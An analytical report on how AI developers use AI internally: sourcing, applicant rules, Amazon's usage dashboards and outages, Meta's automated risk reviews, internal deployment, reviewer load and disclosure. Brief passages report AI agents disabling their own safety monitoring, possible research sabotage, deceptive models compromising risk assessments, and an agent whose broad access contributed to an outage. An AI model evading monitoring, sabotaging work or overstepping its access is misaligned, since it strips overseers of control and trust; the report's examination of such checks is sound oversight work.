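Sourcing is the one task on Anthropic's list that clearly involves choosing between individuals. Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, needs an engineer. It gives a model 5,000 public profiles and asks for the best 50. A recruiter reads those 50 profiles and writes to 40 of the people.

The recruiter has overruled the model ten times, but the review is incomplete because nobody has read the other 4,950 profiles. The recruiter can catch only the people the model wrongly included. If the model tends to pass over people who took five years away from work to raise children, the recruiter will never see an example.

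If Larkfield advertises the job openly, one can argue fairly persuasively that leaving someone off the list is hardly a decision about them. They have lost nothing they had, and they can still apply. Recruiters have always ignored nearly everybody, by searching for keywords or asking friends for names, and no human recruiter would have read 5,000 profiles. The argument is much weaker if Larkfield fills the post from the 40 people before anyone else hears about it, because the model's list then determines who can be considered at all.

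Anthropic's current policy does not name sourcing, but picking 50 people out of 5,000 is ranking them. Anthropic's own guidance calls people who have not applied "candidates to source", so it would be awkward for Anthropic to accept a customer's argument that they are not yet "candidates". A customer could better argue that the list is only research, but this holds only if the recruiter treats the list as one lead among several. OpenAI's phrase about steps that materially affect a person's interests covers sourcing more easily. Google's rule probably does not cover sourcing, because it is hard to identify a right that someone loses by not being headhunted.

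Anthropic's statement that it does not let Claude make hiring decisions is credible in the ordinary sense that people make the offers and the rejections. Claude may still influence who gets hired. Anthropic does not claim otherwise, and it disclosed the sourcing in the sentence just before, so it would be unfair to accuse it of concealment.

Whether this practice meets Anthropic's current standard is unknown, because the company has not said who reviews the lists or whether it tells the people it approaches that Claude found them. It could disclose Claude's role in one sentence of the first email. To review the lists, a recruiter could occasionally read a random hundred of the omitted profiles, which would take an afternoon. The current rule took effect 16 months after the guidance, so the July 2025 practice falls under the June 2024 policy, which already included requirements for high-risk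 uses.

### How an audit measures bias in screening

Outsiders can look for evidence of automated screening in applicant privacy notices and bias audits. A privacy notice describes what an employer does with applicants' data. It can disclose a screening tool, but a statement that the employer "may" use automated tools does not show that it does. A bias audit is better evidence because it contains figures from use or testing. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish a summary of such an audit for some automated hiring tools.

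The central figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who advance.

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply to Larkfield, and its screening tool advances 60 men and 36 women. The selection rates are 30% for men and 18% for women. Dividing 18 by 30 gives an impact ratio of 0.6 for women. Under a common rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. To reach 0.8, the tool would have had to advance 48 women, 12 more than it did.

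A low ratio does not prove discrimination. The women who applied might have had less relevant experience on average, or the gap might be luck. Luck is unlikely here, because if men and women had the same chance of advancing, a gap this large would occur in only about one in 200 such rounds. Luck is a more plausible explanation when the groups are small. If three of ten men and two of ten women advance, the ratio is 0.67, and one different decision would bring it to 1.

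A high ratio can also be misleading. A lenient tool might advance 190 of the 200 men and 156 of the 200 women. The ratio is 0.82, which passes, but the tool has rejected 44 women and only 10 men. Someone who cares about wrongful rejections would want to see those figures too.

Losses also compound across stages. If women have a ratio of exactly 0.8 at each of three stages (screening, assessment and interview), each stage passes when the auditor looks at it alone, but their ratio over the whole process is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Anthropic analyses its hiring metrics with Claude and could calculate this in minutes, but it has not said which metrics it analyses.

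An audit of screening covers only people who applied, so it cannot detect bias in earlier choices about whom to contact. New York's law has the same limit, since it counts only people who have applied for a specific job as candidates. It also covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and the employer is the first to judge whether its tool does. An employer without a published audit may therefore use no screening tool, use one it considers outside the law, or be breaking the law.

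Anthropic's account of its own hiring is not evidence of how other developers hire. We have to treat the extent of automated applicant screening at OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI as unknown until their notices, audits or staff reveal it.

### Anthropic's ban on AI in applications

Anthropic was much stricter about applicants' use of AI in early 2025 than it is now. Its application forms said "please do not use AI assistants during the application process", and applicants had to answer "Yes" to confirm they had read and agreed to this. The company wanted to understand their personal interest in Anthropic and judge how well they communicated without AI. The same notice encouraged people to use AI once they had the job.

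Simon Willison, an open-source developer, noticed that Anthropic's job applications asked candidates not to use AI when applying. 404 Media's *AI Company Asks Job Applicants Not to Use AI in Job Applications* reported that the request appeared in almost all of nearly 150 listed roles, from software engineering to sales, but not in a few technical ones such as mobile product designer. Burleigh (2025), in *AI company Anthropic's ironic warning to job candidates*, wrote that it applied to every job. 404 Media's account is more specific and probably right.

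The ban was in place by 4 February 2025, when an article by Burleigh appeared. Some later reports, including Burleigh's *$61.5 billion tech giant Anthropic has made a major hiring U-turn* (2025), date the ban to May. It cannot have begun then, because the February coverage quotes its wording.

In July Anthropic relaxed its rules on applicants' use of AI. Applicants could now write a first draft and have Claude improve it, and use Claude to research the company and practise answers. They still could not have it invent experience, write their answers from scratch, or help in a live interview or most take-home assessments.

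Critics understandably called the original ban hypocritical, because Anthropic was telling people not to write with a product it sells to help people write. 404 Media argued that the company was trying to get around a problem it was helping to create. Saha (2026), in *When AI companies turn HR into their testing ground*, objected more broadly that Anthropic promoted AI as enhancing people's abilities, then treated it as a distortion when it wanted to measure those abilities.

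A company can consistently sell an AI tool and ask job applicants not to use it, if it wants to see what they can do alone. To show that Anthropic broke its own advice, a critic would need a statement in which it told other employers to accept AI-written applications, and neither 404 Media nor Burleigh cites one. Many employers that don't sell AI had similar rules. Goldman Sachs, for example, told students applying to one of its programmes not to use ChatGPT during interviews.

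The developers' rules for customers, by contrast, all forbid an applicant to lie about having used AI. Anthropic's current policy forbids anyone to "submit AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution", so an applicant who secretly used Claude on another company's test would be breaking Anthropic's rules as well as that company's. Google bans passing off generated content as solely human work in order to deceive, and Meta bans presenting Llama 3's output as human-generated. OpenAI has only a general ban on deceit, which would probably cover the same conduct. These rules don't establish what OpenAI, Google or Meta permits in its own interviews, which each company can decide for itself.

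A better objection to the ban was that it penalised honest applicants. If recruiters cannot detect AI-written text, applicants who ignore the rule gain an advantage over those who follow it. 404 Media considered such text nearly undetectable. In a 2024 CV Genius survey that Burleigh cites, about 74% of hiring managers said they could spot AI in an application, but this measures their confidence, not their accuracy. The ban probably hurt people writing in a second language most, because they benefit most from help with phrasing.

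Anthropic's reasons for the change are less clear than its reasons for the ban. Burleigh infers that the rule was hard to police, that the change gets applicants using the product, and that it is only fair when Anthropic uses Claude on its side of the process. Saha writes that the old position had become "commercially untenable", but offers no evidence of lost business or applicants. Jimmy Gould, Anthropic's head of talent, said on LinkedIn that the company was "experimenting, testing, and being transparent about our approach", and that using AI in hiring required care about fairness and bias.

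The rules are still uneven, because Anthropic allows Claude to write its job descriptions but requires applicants to write their own first drafts. The difference is reasonable, since an application is supposed to be evidence about the applicant, while a job description isn't used to judge the recruiter's writing.

In its July guidance, Anthropic invites other organisations designing a hiring process to "adapt this framework", so critics can now fairly test whether Anthropic follows what it recommends to others. The framework permits candidates to use AI for preparation and polishing, restricts it where the employer wants to see unaided work, and has the employer disclose its own use. On the published evidence, Anthropic appears to follow all of this.

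### Amazon's dashboards and the pressure to use AI

The developers' attitude to AI assistance changes once people have the job. *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything* (Bansal, 2026), a Guardian article, draws on interviews with more than half a dozen current and former Amazon corporate employees. They described a dashboard that shows managers which AI tools each team member uses and how often. The Guardian also viewed a second dashboard, which shows teams their adoption and "depth" of use. Some managers aimed to have at least 80% of their team using AI tools every week. One software engineer said her team's principal engineer had told the people who report to him that he checked the figures daily.

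Amazon's template for promotion documents now includes a question about how the person used AI, alongside older questions about what they did and its impact, according to a supply chain engineer with over a decade at the company. The Wall Street Journal had reported in February that Amazon managers consider who is "all-in on AI" when deciding on promotions.

Amazon disputes this interpretation. Its spokesperson, Montana MacLachlan, told Bansal that "we don't mandate teams use AI tools" and "we don't instruct managers to consider AI utilization" in evaluations. She said the company naturally wanted to know which tools its teams used and whether they worked well, and that the vast majority of teams reported getting a lot of value from them.

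Amazon's denial and the employees' account may both be accurate. A manager can set an 80% goal without instructions from head office, and a form can include a question about AI without managers being told to give the answer any weight. But managers who write promotion documents will answer the question, and an engineer with no AI use to report will look worse than a colleague with a good example. Amazon had also laid off 30,000 people, nearly a tenth of its corporate workforce, in the four months before the article, so staff are likely to treat a manager's preference as a requirement. Denny, another engineer, feared that people who did not adapt would be laid off in the next round.

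The evidence about Microsoft is weaker. Saha reports in the trade publication HRKatha that the company began encouraging AI adoption in 2025 and expected staff to demonstrate AI use as part of their evaluations. Saha does not quote the instruction or say how much AI use counted. Because the article is an editorial, it is a reason to look for the policy itself but not enough to judge Microsoft on.

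None of the usage policies forbids judging employees for not using AI, which is what worried Amazon's staff. The employment clauses protect people from being judged by a model. A dashboard that counts log-ins doesn't judge anyone, and Anthropic's exemption for fixed formulas would apply to it. A customer of Anthropic that promoted people strictly by how often they opened Claude would be managing badly, but it would probably not be breaking the rule on human review.

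Employers have a reasonable case for tracking employees' use of AI. New tools take time to learn, and busy people tend to put off learning them even when it would help. An employer that spends heavily on AI tools needs to know whether anyone uses them. Alex Imas, an economist at Chicago Booth, told Bansal that management's encouragement and training are among the best predictors of whether employees adopt AI and feel it makes them more productive. Amazon offers plenty of training videos, but a user experience researcher there said most were optional and the sessions he had attended focused on building things as fast as possible.

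Counting how often employees use an AI tool is a poor way to find out whether it helps. Denny described a colleague who announced that an AI agent had saved him about a week of work on a feature. Denny then found dozens of comments in the code review from other engineers pointing out basic mistakes. A dashboard would have recorded the colleague as a success and missed the time the reviewers spent. Lisa, the supply chain engineer, found AI useful in about one attempt in three, but her failed attempts would have counted towards the target as much as the successful ones.

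Rewarding use makes the figures even worse, because staff can raise them without doing anything useful. This practice is known in slang as "tokenmaxxing". Developers measure the use of their models in tokens, which are fragments of text, usually a word or part of one. If Larkfield ranked its engineers by tokens, an engineer could rise in the ranking by having an agent summarise the entire code base every morning and deleting the summary unread. Larkfield would pay for the computing. A weekly 80% target is easier to meet, since each person needs to ask only one trivial question a week.

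Bansal's interviews do not show Amazon employees deliberately inflating their numbers in this way, but Denny said the pressure led people to use AI tools "just for the sake of it", which has much the same effect on the figures.

This is a particular problem for a company that sells AI. Amazon's staff should be good judges of whether its tools work, because they use them all day and can compare them with how they worked before. But their praise is weaker evidence once their promotion might depend on enthusiasm. Amazon reportedly changed the questions in Connections, its daily employee survey, from ones about people's teams and careers towards ones such as whether they considered themselves a "power user". Employees who suspect that their answer affects their prospects will give the answer that helps them. MacLachlan's statement that most teams get a lot of value from the tools may well be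 true, but the dashboards make it harder to believe.

Saha reports that Anthropic studied its employees' use of its coding assistant and found that the average difficulty rating of the tasks they took on rose from 3.2 to 3.8. Harder tasks do not necessarily mean better results, and the company was studying its own product, but a change in task difficulty is more informative than a count of how often employees opened the program.

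AI developers say publicly that AI should assist people and leave judgement to them. OpenAI's proposals of April 2026 would give workers formal input into how AI is used at work. It would be unfair to hold Amazon to those proposals, which it did not write. Amazon's own spokesperson said that the tools can help employees work more efficiently and that nobody has to use them. For that to be true in practice, engineers must be able to decide that a task does not need AI without being penalised. Ifeoma Ajunwa, the law professor, told Bansal that employees are generally better placed than management to judge which tools help them. The 80% goals suggest that at least some Amazon managers disagree. If the employees' accounts are right, the teams with such goals did not follow Amazon's stated position. It is unknown whether the same is true of Amazon as a whole, because the employees also said that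 every team treats the dashboard differently.

### Reviews written with a model

A manager can also have a model write the performance review itself. The developers' rules on employment decisions do apply to this use, but how much the rules require depends on what the manager asks the model to do.

Suppose a Larkfield manager decides to rate an employee four out of five, types up six supporting points and asks Claude to turn them into two pages of prose. Under Anthropic's policy this is probably internal drafting. The prose may be bland, and it may exaggerate a weakness the manager mentioned in passing, but the manager chose the rating before involving Claude.

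If the manager uploads a year of the employee's messages and project notes and asks Claude for a rating, that counts as "evaluating a worker's performance". Anthropic would require a qualified person to review the rating properly and the employer to tell the worker that AI was used. A proper review would be difficult because the manager asked Claude to avoid reading a year of messages. A three out of five will look plausible unless it contradicts something the manager remembers. If the records included figures on AI use, Claude would also be rating the employee partly on how much they used Claude.

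In the second case, OpenAI would also require human review if the rating had serious enough consequences, and Google would require human supervision if the rating harmed the employee's rights. The finished document might look the same in both cases, with the manager's name at the bottom. Of these three companies, only Anthropic requires the employer to tell the worker that AI had a part in the rating, but its rule does not require the manager to say whether they chose the rating before or after seeing Claude's answer.

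## Human checks on AI used inside the companies

Much of the AI work inside these companies consists of writing code, assessing product changes and helping to build the next model, and involves no decision about an employee. The models' mistakes can still affect millions of people outside the companies.

The developers tell customers to keep people in charge of such systems. The rules on human review from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic cover employment and other high-stakes decisions. OpenAI also lists "Human Control" among its core safety principles, according to the Future of Life Institute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing, and wants companies to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's.

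The general advice is to keep a person responsible for what an agent does, review consequential actions before they take effect, and test a model before deploying it. The rules for customers are mostly about decisions about individuals, so they hardly cover an agent that edits a shopping site's code. For that kind of work, it is fairer to judge the companies by whether they address the reason for the rules, which is that agents make mistakes and can act on them before anyone notices.

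### Where a person can stop an agent

Suppose Larkfield's billing system is slow, and an engineer asks an agent to fix it. A person can stop the work at four stages.

| Stage | What happens | Who can stop it | How the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | An engineer describes the job and chooses which systems the agent may change | The engineer, or whoever grants access | The agent gets more access than the job needs |
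| Work | The agent reads documents, edits code and runs commands | Anyone following the work, or a colleague whose approval the agent must wait for | Nobody is following it |
| Review | A second engineer reads the finished change | The reviewer | The reviewer approves it without understanding it |
| Release | Larkfield puts the change on the live system | Whoever has authority over releases | That person is under pressure to ship |

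The early checks take the least effort. An agent without permission to delete billing records cannot delete them by mistake, even if the reviewer is careless. The later checks also depend on the early ones, because an agent that can change the live system directly can skip review. After release, Larkfield can restore the old code, but customers may already have paid the wrong bills.

Someone also needs the power to refuse a release. For new models, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found this power poorly defined at several developers. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. xAI has no defined decision-maker. When an executive overrules a safety group, a human is still in control, but that person may have the most to gain from the release.

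### Amazon's outages and the disputed sign-off rule

In December 2025, a spending tracker for customers of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), failed in one region. According to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption involving Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. In a passage The Stack quoted from the same newspaper, a senior employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention".

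Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It also said no customer had contacted it about the interruption.

These accounts conflict less than Amazon's reply suggests. If both are right, an engineer had broader permissions than expected and the agent used them, so the first check failed and the agent never reached the third. Amazon confirms that it then added a human check, "mandatory peer review for production access" (access to live systems), although The Stack pointed out that the company had not specified who counts as a peer or whether the requirement covers access by agents. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* reported that Amazon's own Kiro users had not always had a colleague review the AI's code.

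The better-known sign-off rule is much less certain. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week in early March 2026, including a six-hour failure that stopped customers from checking out or seeing prices. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's technology, devoted part of a weekly meeting to the incidents. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of an email in which Treadwell planned to have senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. In documents obtained by CNBC, he proposed "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site and acknowledged that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established.

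Amazon says that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false. The email is good evidence that Amazon planned the sign-off, but no public evidence shows that it took effect. Amazon may have dropped the idea, or it may have added checks to all critical changes, whether or not they involved AI. The second possibility would fit both "controlled friction" and the denial.

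The causes are also in dispute. The Financial Times saw two versions of the meeting document and reported that the first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, but that someone deleted the phrase before the meeting. Whoever deleted it may have been trying to protect Amazon's AI programme or correcting a careless draft. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code.

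In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI", which is hard to accept in full because the advice came from an AI tool. Its claim that its systems should have limited the damage from one team's error is more convincing. A person stood between the AI and the live site, as the developers recommend. That engineer could have rejected the tool's advice, but apparently didn't know it was out of date.

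The incidents are evidence of how well Amazon's internal checks worked. They do not make the company a hypocrite, because neither Roytburg nor Rogelberg cites a rule for customers that Amazon itself broke.

### Meta's automated risk reviews

A year earlier, by contrast, Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, NPR reported, citing internal documents (Allyn and Bond, 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*). Until then, staff had assessed nearly all new features for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, asking whether a change might violate privacy, harm minors or spread misleading content.

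Under the old process, a product team could not launch until the risk assessors approved. Under the new process, the team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which identifies risks and sets requirements. The team then verifies for itself that it has met them. A person may still review a project if it involves new risks or the team wants more feedback, but this is no longer the default.

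Meta confirmed that it was automating reviews but said that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people still handled novel and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. Michel Protti, its chief privacy officer for product, had told staff that the change would "simplify decision-making". But the documents showed that Meta was also considering automating reviews that covered AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content, categories that are hard to see as entirely low-risk.

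The plan's safety depends heavily on who decides that a change is low-risk. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that the company does not judge them mainly on privacy but does judge product teams on how quickly they launch. He added that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises".

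Automation can also improve human review. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, said companies that want both speed and quality would need more AI, because people can only do so much in a given time. She also wanted people to check the automated systems. If Meta kept its experienced reviewers and sent them the dangerous cases, they could spend more time on each. Allyn and Bond's sources feared that less scrutiny would just let more products launch faster.

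Meta's audits are weaker protection than they may seem. An audit after launch can measure how often the system makes mistakes but cannot stop the launch, and a small sample can easily miss rare mistakes. If Larkfield's system approves 900 changes, nine of them wrongly, and auditors re-examine a random 5%, they will miss all nine mistakes about 63% of the time.

Meta's Llama 3 policy does not require customers to have a human review AI decisions, so the automation does not contradict it. However, current and former employees told Allyn and Bond that Meta was legally required to review its products for privacy under an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. As with the keystroke programme, Europeans could get more protection, because Meta's Irish headquarters would still make decisions about products and user data in the EU.

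It is unknown whether Meta reached the 90% figure, and whether people or an AI system carried out the privacy review of the keystroke programme in 2026.

### Staff use before outside testing ends

A developer's own staff are usually the first to use its new model for real work. In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute distinguished development access, for teams building or testing the model, from broad internal deployment, when many teams use it normally. The institute asked whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment, and OpenAI answered "after".

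One other company answered "before". It was Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, since Z.ai had commissioned no outside tests. But the Institute's summary says that only OpenAI disclosed the order, so it is safest not to credit any of the three by name.

The survey also covered what companies require before staff use a model widely. For some developers, the Institute relied on published safety frameworks instead.

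| Company | Stated position on internal use | Where stated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Monitors internal coding agents; requires extra safeguards for large-scale internal use of models with "High" hacking ability | Survey and framework |
| Anthropic | Has a "nuanced rigorous approach" that depends on the product, the type of harm and the use | Survey |
| Google DeepMind | Once a model reaches a set capability level, will assess high-risk internal use and add safeguards if the remaining risk is unacceptable | Framework |
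| Meta | Will regularly assess catastrophic risk from internal use and report to authorities "as appropriate" | Framework |
| xAI | No public plan found; did not answer the survey | None |
| Z.ai | Has formal rules, less strict than for public release; keeps records of all internal use for at least 30 days | Survey |

Anthropic's survey answer is the least informative of the three because almost any set of safeguards would fit it. Z.ai, the Chinese developer, says that its internal rules are weaker than its external ones. The Index omits Microsoft and Amazon, so there are no comparable answers for them.

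OpenAI's answers, including "after", concerned GPT-5.5. The company gave outside testers early versions of the model as well as the final candidates, so some tests may have started before most staff had access, even though they finished later.

Still, if tests only have to finish before public release, staff may use a model for weeks before the results are in. Suppose Larkfield finishes training a model on 1 March, opens it to all staff on 8 March, gets the last results from outside testers on 5 April and plans a public release for 12 April. If those results show that the model sometimes ignores limits on its access, Larkfield can cancel the release. But the model has already been writing Larkfield's code for four weeks, and someone must work out which parts of that code to trust. If Larkfield had planned to use the model only internally, a rule about public release would not have required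 the tests.

Release tests may also check for the wrong danger. When the public uses a model, a major worry is misuse. Staff are less likely to misuse it, but they give it access to the company's systems and secrets. OpenAI said in its answer that internal use of models with strong hacking skills matters "not because of misuse" but because such a model might succeed if it tried to sabotage research. ABC News reported OpenAI's disclosure that agents had weakened its safety monitoring (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026).

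Letting some staff use a model early helps a company find faults, and the company can withdraw a tool from its own employees more easily than from millions of customers. The Institute recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad use, which still lets development teams work with the model early.

OpenAI's outside testing before release matches its White House commitment to have outsiders look for dangerous faults. But the reason for that commitment also applies to its staff's use of AI, so the company has only partly met it.

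Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy proposes that developers enforce their usage policies internally against employees "up to and including the CEO". The Institute notes that this appears only as a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic has not promised to follow it. Anthropic may do so anyway, but if a manager misused Claude on staff, they could not point to a public commitment to enforce the policy.

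### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better models, which then do the same.

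Anthropic's two-week wait covers only capabilities research. As worded, it does not stop staff from using the model on the first day for safety research, marketing or customer support. It also does not require a particular test result or anyone's approval before capabilities researchers use the model on day 15. People could examine the model during the two weeks, but the promise does not require them to.

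Some tasks will be hard to classify as capabilities research or not, such as when an engineer uses the new model on day five to fix a fault in the software that trains other models. An outsider would need to see the work and know its purpose to tell. Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, and in October it agreed to an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Evaluators with access like an employee's could check whether the company keeps to the wait, if that is part of their job.

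Fourteen days is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei himself recommends. Two companies in the Future of Life Institute's survey said they had given an outside tester more than two weeks of continuous access, so a tester on that schedule would still be working when Anthropic's wait ended.

Critics consider the wait far too short. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude might come between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely capable AI. The waits would then add 84 days in total, compared with 360 to 540 days at the length Amodei recommends. Even the longer wait would not satisfy Häggström, who wants development to stop altogether. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international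 agreement.

Anthropic can reply that a long wait adopted by one company mainly helps its rivals. Amodei presents the wait as an experiment and says it may become longer. The company has also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, and that delay affects more kinds of work than the wait does. Before any law required it, Anthropic adopted a weak version of a rule it wants for everyone, so its practice partly matches its public position. The wait is too new for anyone to judge how Anthropic applies it.

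### Approving code and understanding it

Amodei says AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies. A company can still require a person to approve every change, but the reviewers have to keep up with the amount of code AI produces.

Suppose five junior engineers at Larkfield each work with an agent and submit eight changes a day, and one senior engineer must sign off on all 40. At 15 minutes each, the reviews take ten hours a day. Larkfield can hire more senior engineers, accept fewer changes or let the reviews get shorter. At three minutes each, the reviews take two hours, and the company can still truthfully say that a senior engineer approves every change. If Amazon had adopted the sign-off rule in Treadwell's reported email, it would have faced the same choice soon after its large layoffs.

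Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that delaying the training of its next model had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, The Straits Times reported. If one reviewer spent ten minutes checking each fix, the work would take 3,000 hours, or 75 weeks full-time.

Individual tasks are also getting longer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from 2026, could work for at least 16 hours. A manager can question a person during a task that long and correct a mistake early, but a reviewer who sees only an agent's finished work has to find the mistake after the agent has built on it.

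Careful reading also needs uninterrupted time. Roytburg cites an analysis of 164,000 workers by ActivTrak, which makes workplace monitoring software. After workers adopted AI tools, they spent more than twice as long on email and messaging and 9% less time on focused work. The figures cover many kinds of employer and do not prove that AI caused the change, but they give little reason to expect AI tools to free up the time reviewers need.

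A reviewer can approve a change without understanding it, because the automated tests passed and nothing looked wrong. To understand Larkfield's billing fix, the reviewer would need to know what happens if a customer pays twice in the same second, and why the agent removed a check that an engineer added years ago. The author usually knew such things when people wrote the code, and the reviewer was a second person looking it over. If an agent wrote it, the reviewer may be the only person who ever understands it, and perhaps no one will if the reviewer is in a hurry.

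Companies can reduce the burden without giving up human control by restricting what agents may change, letting automated tests reject obvious faults, and saving people's attention for changes that could do serious damage. Meta gave much the same justification for its risk reviews. The approach works better if someone other than the team that wants to launch decides which changes are serious. Lukasz Olejnik, a cybersecurity consultant, told Rogelberg that he objected to "speed for its own sake", not to companies deploying AI.

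Developers can also have one model check another's work. A model does not tire after many reviews, and it may catch errors that a person would miss. But Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy says the company expects AI to do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments, and that models capable of deception could compromise those assessments. A person who reads only the checking model's summary has to trust its account of the other model's work.

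The number of approvals is therefore poor evidence of human control. Better evidence would be how long reviewers spend on a change, how often they send work back, and whether they can explain a randomly chosen change a week later.

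## What the companies disclose about their own AI use

Outsiders can judge the human checks inside an AI developer only if the company publishes something about them. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish a fair amount about how their staff use AI, and both want the law to require some disclosure from every leading developer. Most of this material is about how fast their research is going.

### Positions on transparency rules

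Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, in September 2025, while it was still a bill. The law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models when they release them and notify the state of serious incidents. Anthropic said it would have preferred a federal rule. It was already doing much of what the bill required, so the bill required fewer changes from it than from a company without a framework, though Anthropic gave up the freedom to stop those practices.

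OpenAI was less supportive. In August 2025 it asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to treat developers as compliant if they already followed comparable federal or European rules. A year earlier OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. That bill would also have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm, so a company could oppose it and still favour disclosure.

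The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a better test because it has a separate chapter on transparency. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. In December 2025, xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

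OpenAI has since moved towards supporting compulsory disclosure. Its *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) argues that OpenAI and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress towards AI that improves itself. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules at the same time.

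The Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI and Google DeepMind in July to align their policy positions with their safety commitments. It gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, Meta a D+ and xAI a D. Those grades cover policy engagement as well as disclosure, and they predate OpenAI's September statement.

### Employees, regulators and the public

A company may disclose its AI use to its staff but not to the public, or to a regulator but not to its staff.

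| Audience | What it learns | When | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Which AI tools to use; at Meta, that software was recording their screens; at Amazon, their team's AI use | Often when the system starts, though Meta told WIRED before its staff that it had halted the recording | Mostly the employer |
| Regulators | In California, serious safety incidents and summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of models | Within 15 days for most incidents; normally every three months for the summaries | The legislature |
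| The public | Research speed, productivity and selected failures | When the company publishes, or when someone leaks | The company or the leaker |

California exempts the incident reports and risk summaries from its public-records law. The state may therefore know things about a developer's internal AI use that the public and most of the developer's employees can't find out. The exemption has a sensible purpose, since a report on how an agent escaped its controls could help someone reproduce the escape.

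The outside evaluators embedded at Anthropic may see more than any of the three. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, their job is to verify safety practices and report incidents. How much the public learns from them depends on what Anthropic lets them publish, and there is already one example.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. That is a respectable reason if a company wants the whole industry to slow down, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead could give the same one. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so readers at least know that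 they cannot check the conclusions themselves.

### OpenAI's reports on its own staff

In 2026, OpenAI published three sets of figures about its internal AI use. The first, *How agents are transforming work*, appeared in June and covered the whole company. Codex, the company's agent for coding and other office work, had become the main AI tool in every department, including Legal and Recruiting, and produced 99.8% of the tokens that OpenAI's models generated for staff.

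The underlying paper, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), reports that the median researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role 13 times as many. All six authors list an affiliation with OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors. The counts are probably accurate, since they come from OpenAI's own usage data, but like Amazon's dashboards they measure use rather than results.

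The September report concentrated on research. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, and the research organisation got 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. OpenAI also tried to measure success by having a model classify what agents had achieved in staff sessions, estimate how long a person would have needed, and leave out cases with an uncertain outcome. Even among successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half had needed someone to intervene at least once.

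OpenAI published the third set of figures in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October, agents working without human intervention completed an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% over the same period.

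The 46% figure covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate to AI, and it averages very different kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents failed at three quarters of complex coding tasks for inference, the work of running a finished model. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so part of the improvement may come from better choices about what to delegate.

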